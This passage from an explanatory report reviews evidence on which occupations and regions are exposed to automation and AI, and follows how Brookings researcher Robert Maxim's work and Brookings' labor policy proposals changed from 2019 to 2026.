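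The timing is also less convincing with Webb's scores. Demand for AI specialists began rising quickly around 2015. On the Felten measure without controls, the fall in other hiring came almost entirely after 2014, as one would expect if AI had caused it. On Webb's measure, the fall was about 7.5% in 2010–14 and about 9.7% in 2014–18, so something else was probably already reducing hiring.

Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that AI had replaced some labor in exposed workplaces. But they found no detectable effect on employment or wages in more exposed occupations or industries, which they attributed to AI still being small relative to the labor market. Brookings scored occupations, not workplaces, so the finding on occupations is the most relevant to the November study. Acemoglu and colleagues' sample leaves out firms in information and in professional and business services, because many of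 them sell AI. These firms employ many of the programmers and analysts at the top of the November list.

Employment figures can miss disruption, however, if employers replace some workers while hiring others. Frank and colleagues therefore used monthly state records from 2010 to 2020 to calculate the share of workers in each broad occupational group who were receiving unemployment benefits. In Nebraska, computing jobs became a larger share of employment while computing workers became more likely to be on benefits.

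Individual exposure scores predicted unemployment risk poorly. Together, the scores explained 18% of the variation in that risk beyond what education, skills, season and region explained. The researchers take this as a sign that automation affects unemployment.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. One of the scores tested was OpenAI's rating of exposure to language models, which employers barely used before 2020. Any link between that score and unemployment in the 2010s must come from something else those occupations have in common. The same could be true of the other scores, even if the combined scores are useful for identifying workers who are likely to need help.

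### Early evidence on generative AI

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) uses a measure called observed exposure, which tries to account for the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. A task counts only if a language model could do it and people use Claude for it at work often enough, and automated tasks again get twice the weight of assisted ones. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

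Computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts ranked among the most exposed. According to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*, hiring of young workers had slowed in highly exposed jobs, while overall unemployment had changed little since late 2022.

These two findings are compatible. A graduate who never gets a first programming job is not counted as an unemployed programmer, and people without a work history usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. If generative AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, the benefit records that Frank and colleagues used would miss much of the effect.

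Slower hiring in exposed jobs does not prove that AI caused the slowdown. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes affected exposed occupations at about the time ChatGPT appeared. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), researchers at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, criticize the habit of treating a weak technology job market or rising unemployment among recent graduates as evidence of AI job losses.

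Schmidt, Seegmiller and their co-authors come closer to isolating AI's effect by using differences in exposure that arose from firms' earlier hiring patterns, which are less likely to reflect current business conditions. But their data end in 2023, too early to capture much of generative AI's effect.

### Exposed occupations that are expected to grow

Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are projected to grow from 2023 to 2033, including accountants, information security analysts and engineers, while data entry workers, payroll clerks and customer service representatives are projected to decline. Erik Vasilauskas and Michael Horrigan of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organization in Michigan, reported this in *AI exposure and the future of work* (October 2025). They rated occupations on 16 tasks that AI could affect and matched them with BLS employment projections.

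BLS projects that employment of personal financial advisors will grow 17.1% over the same decade. Automated services now compete with them at their core tasks, but BLS expects demand for human advice to remain strong. TechInformed reports that BLS expects the number of word processors and typists to fall 34% by 2035. Clerical jobs like these were shrinking long before generative AI, so even an accurate projection would not show how much of the decline was due to AI.

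The BLS projections are not a test of the exposure scores, because the projections partly reflect BLS economists' judgments about how technology will affect each job. They have also been badly wrong, both too high and too low. BLS expected jobs for ticket and reservation agents to grow by 8% from 2008 to 2018, but they fell by 21%. Customer service jobs, which BLS now expects to shrink, grew almost twice as fast as it had projected for that decade.

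### None of these tests covers metropolitan areas

The best-known results of both Brookings studies were their maps, but none of these studies tests whether the metropolitan areas at the top of the rankings later lost more jobs than those at the bottom. Acemoglu and colleagues mostly compare workplaces in the same local labor market, which removes differences between places. Frank and colleagues studied states and found that individual scores predicted unemployment rates poorly, and that each score's usefulness varied widely from state to state.

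The OECD results suggest that a ranking that works for occupations may not work for places. Jobs grew more slowly in occupations with more automation risk, but not in countries with more automation risk. One possible explanation, according to the OECD, is that automation may also have raised productivity, which lowers prices and increases demand for workers elsewhere in the economy. The same could happen within a metropolitan area, although some of the new jobs might appear in other places.

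A test of the Brookings rankings would also have to separate job losses caused by automation from those caused by the pandemic. Las Vegas, which ranked near the top in January 2019, lost many hotel and restaurant jobs in 2020 when people stopped traveling.

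## What has Maxim written since about technology and regional labor markets?

Since 2019, Maxim has moved from studying automation to studying the economies of Native American Tribes. He does not appear to have published anything on generative AI, and his Brookings biography lists no work on it, so the views in Brookings' generative AI studies are those of the colleagues who wrote them. But in early 2019 he helped write detailed proposals for the workers and places that the January study ranked as most exposed.

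### A benefit for every displaced worker

In 2019, factory workers who lost their jobs because of imports could apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program that offered retraining and, for people in training, another 18 months of income support after unemployment benefits ran out. Workers replaced by robots were not eligible, because TAA covered only jobs lost to foreign competition.

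In the policy chapter of the January study, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) proposed a Universal Adjustment Benefit for anyone whose workplace closed, moved or eliminated their position. Maxim and Muro (2019) made the case again in a February commentary, *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force*. The benefit had three parts:

- Career counseling, with automatic enrollment. Most workers had to apply for help with their job search, so many missed out.
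- Training for all displaced workers, whatever the cause. In fiscal year 2015, only 12% of people in the main federal workforce program received training, compared with more than half of those in TAA.
- Income support. Every state would pay at least six months of unemployment benefits, at a time when some paid as little as 12 weeks. People in training would get support until they finished, for up to at least two years.

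The training figures cover who took courses but not whether the courses led to jobs. Muro and colleagues recognized that it is hard to persuade older workers who left school decades ago to retrain, and they wanted courses tied to openings at local employers. For people still in work, they proposed tax credits for companies that train staff and portable savings accounts that workers could spend on courses.

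About half of displaced workers who were rehired full-time took a pay cut, and more than a quarter lost at least a fifth of their income. The authors therefore wanted wage insurance for all displaced workers. TAA already paid some workers aged 55 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, up to $10,000. On those terms, someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000 would get $4,000 a year. The payments may also encourage people to accept a new job sooner.

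States would subsidize jobs for people who struggle to get hired even when jobs are plentiful, such as the long-term unemployed. The authors preferred this to the existing federal tax credit for employers because studies had found that subsidized jobs programs created more new jobs. States could also attach the subsidy to a particular worker, which would make it easier to add support such as child care.

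The United States spent 0.1% of GDP on training and job-matching programs, less than half its 1985 share and less than any other OECD country except Mexico. The authors called for more money, but neither the chapter nor the commentary gives a total cost for their proposals.

### Help for vulnerable places

The federal government had tended to give small grants to many struggling places, few of which had good prospects. Muro and colleagues wanted it to choose about 10 medium-sized metropolitan areas by competition and give each a large package of research funding, tax benefits and infrastructure, with matching investment from states and companies. These "growth poles" would help surrounding areas grow. For the worst-hit communities, they suggested hiring credits or job subsidies, limited to new hires so that companies would not collect money for existing jobs.

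They also wanted companies in exposed regions to adopt more automation and AI. Their model was the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network that helps small and medium-sized manufacturers use new technology. Since automation can add or cut jobs at a firm, depending on demand, some towns could lose jobs under this policy.

One precedent was the Defense Department's aid to communities that lose a military base. A 2013 government audit found that slight majorities of these communities had unemployment at or below the national average. That doesn't prove the aid worked. Base closures are also easier to plan for, because a base closes in a known place on an announced date, while automation removes jobs gradually and in many places at once.

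### The 2020 recession forecast

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut restaurants and disrupted factories, the January study's team published *The robots are ready as the COVID-19 recession spreads* at Brookings. It predicted that any recession would bring a spike in labor-replacing automation.

The authors argued that automation comes in bursts because recessions speed it up, even though unemployed people may accept lower wages. When revenue falls quickly, workers become more expensive relative to what a firm earns, so employers lay off less-skilled workers and replace them with machines and more skilled workers.

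They cited Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu's finding that 88% of job losses across three recessions were in routine occupations. They also cited Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn's study of almost 100 million online job postings from before and after the Great Recession of 2007–09. Hershbein and Kahn found that firms in the metropolitan areas the recession hit hardest were replacing routine workers with a mix of technology and more skilled employees.

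The forecast covered food service and retail as well as factories and offices. The evidence for food service was weaker because the January study had described food preparation as relatively unaffected by computer-era automation. Earlier recessions are therefore a poor guide to whether restaurants automate in a downturn. Many restaurants also closed because of the virus and could rehire the same workers when they reopened.

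The recession did not leave lasting mass unemployment. By August 2022, the national unemployment rate was below 4%, according to figures in Brookings' *Native Americans are getting left behind in the remote work economy*. But low unemployment doesn't show whether employers had automated, since a laid-off cashier may have found a different kind of job. A better test, following Hershbein and Kahn's approach, would be to check whether routine, low-wage jobs came back more slowly in the places with the deepest downturns.

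The economist Jason Furman (2024) wrote in *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past*, an essay for EIG, that work had changed "surprisingly little" in 15 years, except for the shift to working from home, which most discussions before 2020 had largely ignored. This is one expert's judgment and not a test of the forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with a large burst of automation after 2020.

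### Remote work and Tribal economies

Maxim's next study of technology and jobs was about working from home. In 2022, he and Matthew Gregg of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to see which workers had gained access to remote work. Maxim, who is Mashpee Wampanoag, now leads Brookings' work on Tribal economies.

In *Telework could help tribes curb outmigration*, Peters (2022) reported for Marketplace that 23% of Native workers were working remotely because of COVID-19 at the height of the pandemic, compared with 31% of white workers. By early summer 2022, the gap had narrowed to two percentage points, according to Trahant, writing for the Native news outlet ICT. Some of that narrowing was probably automatic, because the figures count only people working remotely due to the pandemic, and the largest possible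 gap shrank as their number fell.

Native workers are overrepresented in frontline jobs that people cannot do from home, which helped explain the remote-work gap at first. The Minneapolis Fed's *Native Americans have fewer opportunities to work remotely* notes that this explained less of the gap over time. Gregg and Maxim found that differences in occupation did not fully explain the gap from May 2021 to April 2022. They suggested other causes, including poor internet access, overcrowded housing and job discrimination. Peters cites estimates that up to 18% of Native people on reservations have no internet connection.

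The 2019 estimates scored occupations rather than people, so they cannot show that two people in the same job have different chances of using a new technology.

Maxim's emphasis on migration also changed. The January study had called for more help for workers willing to move, and cited a proposal for a tax credit of up to $15,000 for moves of more than 200 miles. In 2022, Maxim told Peters that people who leave find it harder to keep ties to their culture, and that population loss weakens Native nations' ability to "operate as sovereign political entities". He saw remote work as a way for people to take distant jobs without leaving home. He told Trahant that no single policy would close the gap and that Tribal economies needed sustained investment. The two positions are compatible, since moving can help the person who leaves and still harm their community.

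The January study had also discussed "places left behind" by automation and other economic change. Maxim took up that theme in a spring 2025 lecture, "Investing in 'Left Behind' Places: Learning from Native American Tribal Communities".

### Native workers in the exposure estimates

Maxim has also written about how federal economic data exclude Native Americans, a problem that affects his own exposure estimates. The January study estimated an average automation potential of 45% for American Indian workers, second only to the 47% for Hispanic workers. The November study left out Native workers for lack of data, so it cannot show whether their relative position changed when the measure switched from automation to AI.

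In late 2021, Brookings' *The monthly jobs report ignores Native Americans* pointed out that BLS published no monthly figures for Native Americans, because its sample of them was too small. Native unemployment had reached 28.6% early in the pandemic. By August 2022 it had fallen to 4.9%, still more than a percentage point above the national rate.

The figures also depend on who counts as Native American. Many Native people identify with more than one race, but some statistics count only those who choose American Indian or Alaska Native alone. Maxim, Gabriel Sanchez and Kimberly Huyser recommended in 2023 that statistics include multiracial Native people too, according to *The Employment Situation of Native Americans* (2024). Including them gives researchers a larger sample, but it could also raise or lower an estimate such as the 45% if they tend to hold different jobs from people who identify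 as Native alone.

### Brookings' proposals in 2019 and 2026

In June 2026, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* set out a new framework for AI's effects on work, sorting policies into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence employers' and workers' choices, "buffers" that reduce hardship, and "shifts" that change the role of paid work. Its author mentions writing a 2024 Time essay with Molly Kinder and Mark Muro, and Time's contributor page lists Xavier de Souza Briggs as their co-author.

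| Issue | January 2019 agenda | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing automation | Opposed | Supported in some cases, to buy time |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Extend similar help to all displaced workers | Create something much more effective |
| Training | Expand it and link it to local employers | Reform it, since training alone does not create good jobs |
| Wage insurance | For all displaced workers | One option among several |
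| Regions | About 10 growth poles, plus aid to hard-hit places | "AI readiness" planning and support |
| Larger changes | Portable benefits and public health insurance options | Also a shorter work week and public wealth funds |

The biggest change is in the advice on automation. In 2019, Muro and colleagues urged leaders not to curb technological change, because productivity growth would support wages and jobs. The 2026 framework favors limits on replacing workers while companies continue to adopt AI. One example is a 2025 Illinois law that bars using AI in place of community college faculty.

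Briggs also wants governments to influence how companies use AI, drawing on another Brookings paper. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. According to Briggs, they would encourage such tools through government purchasing, taxes and investment. The 2019 agenda called for research on collaboration between people and AI but put more emphasis on helping workers adjust to whichever technologies companies chose.

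Several of the 2019 proposals did not depend on which places were most exposed. The Universal Adjustment Benefit would cover both a receptionist in San Jose and a machine operator in Toledo. Both agendas also use Denmark as a model, which makes it fairly easy to lay people off but offers generous benefits and help finding work. But benefit levels might need to change, because the 2019 proposal tied the maximum payment to local average wages, which would replace only a small part of a well-paid programmer's salary. By 2026, the proposals under discussion included more generous unemployment insurance for white-collar workers.

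The training advice depended more on the old rankings of occupations. Software developers' tasks were rated only 8% automatable, so it made sense to recommend coding boot camps and more computer science in schools. Software work is now among the most exposed, and Briggs recommends preparing people for nursing and the building trades instead. Muro and colleagues partly anticipated this when they wrote that social skills might come to matter more than "narrower technical skills such as programming".

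The regional proposals relied most on the map of exposure. In 2019, Brookings' *A governor's policy playbook to address disruptions from automation and artificial intelligence* used the January estimates to describe the Midwest, Great Plains and South as most exposed. It advised governors to direct resources to the most exposed communities and to build up selected mid-size cities as regional hubs. The January study also described university towns such as Charlottesville, Virginia, and state capitals such as Santa Fe, New Mexico, as relatively well insulated. But Route Fifty reported that Muro's 2026 work with Manning flagged university towns, state capitals and small metropolitan areas for their clerical jobs. The 2019 study had also flagged small metropolitan areas, but mainly for factory work.

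Exposure differs only modestly between metropolitan areas on both the older and newer maps, so a growth-pole program limited to 10 of them would miss most displaced workers, though governments could still choose the 10 by competition using the newer map. Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington think tank that studied the lessons of trade adjustment aid, recommends place-based policies even where job losses are spread across many places. In November 2026, Brookings' *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* advised all states to build their AI economies on workforce skills, adoption by industry and physical infrastructure.
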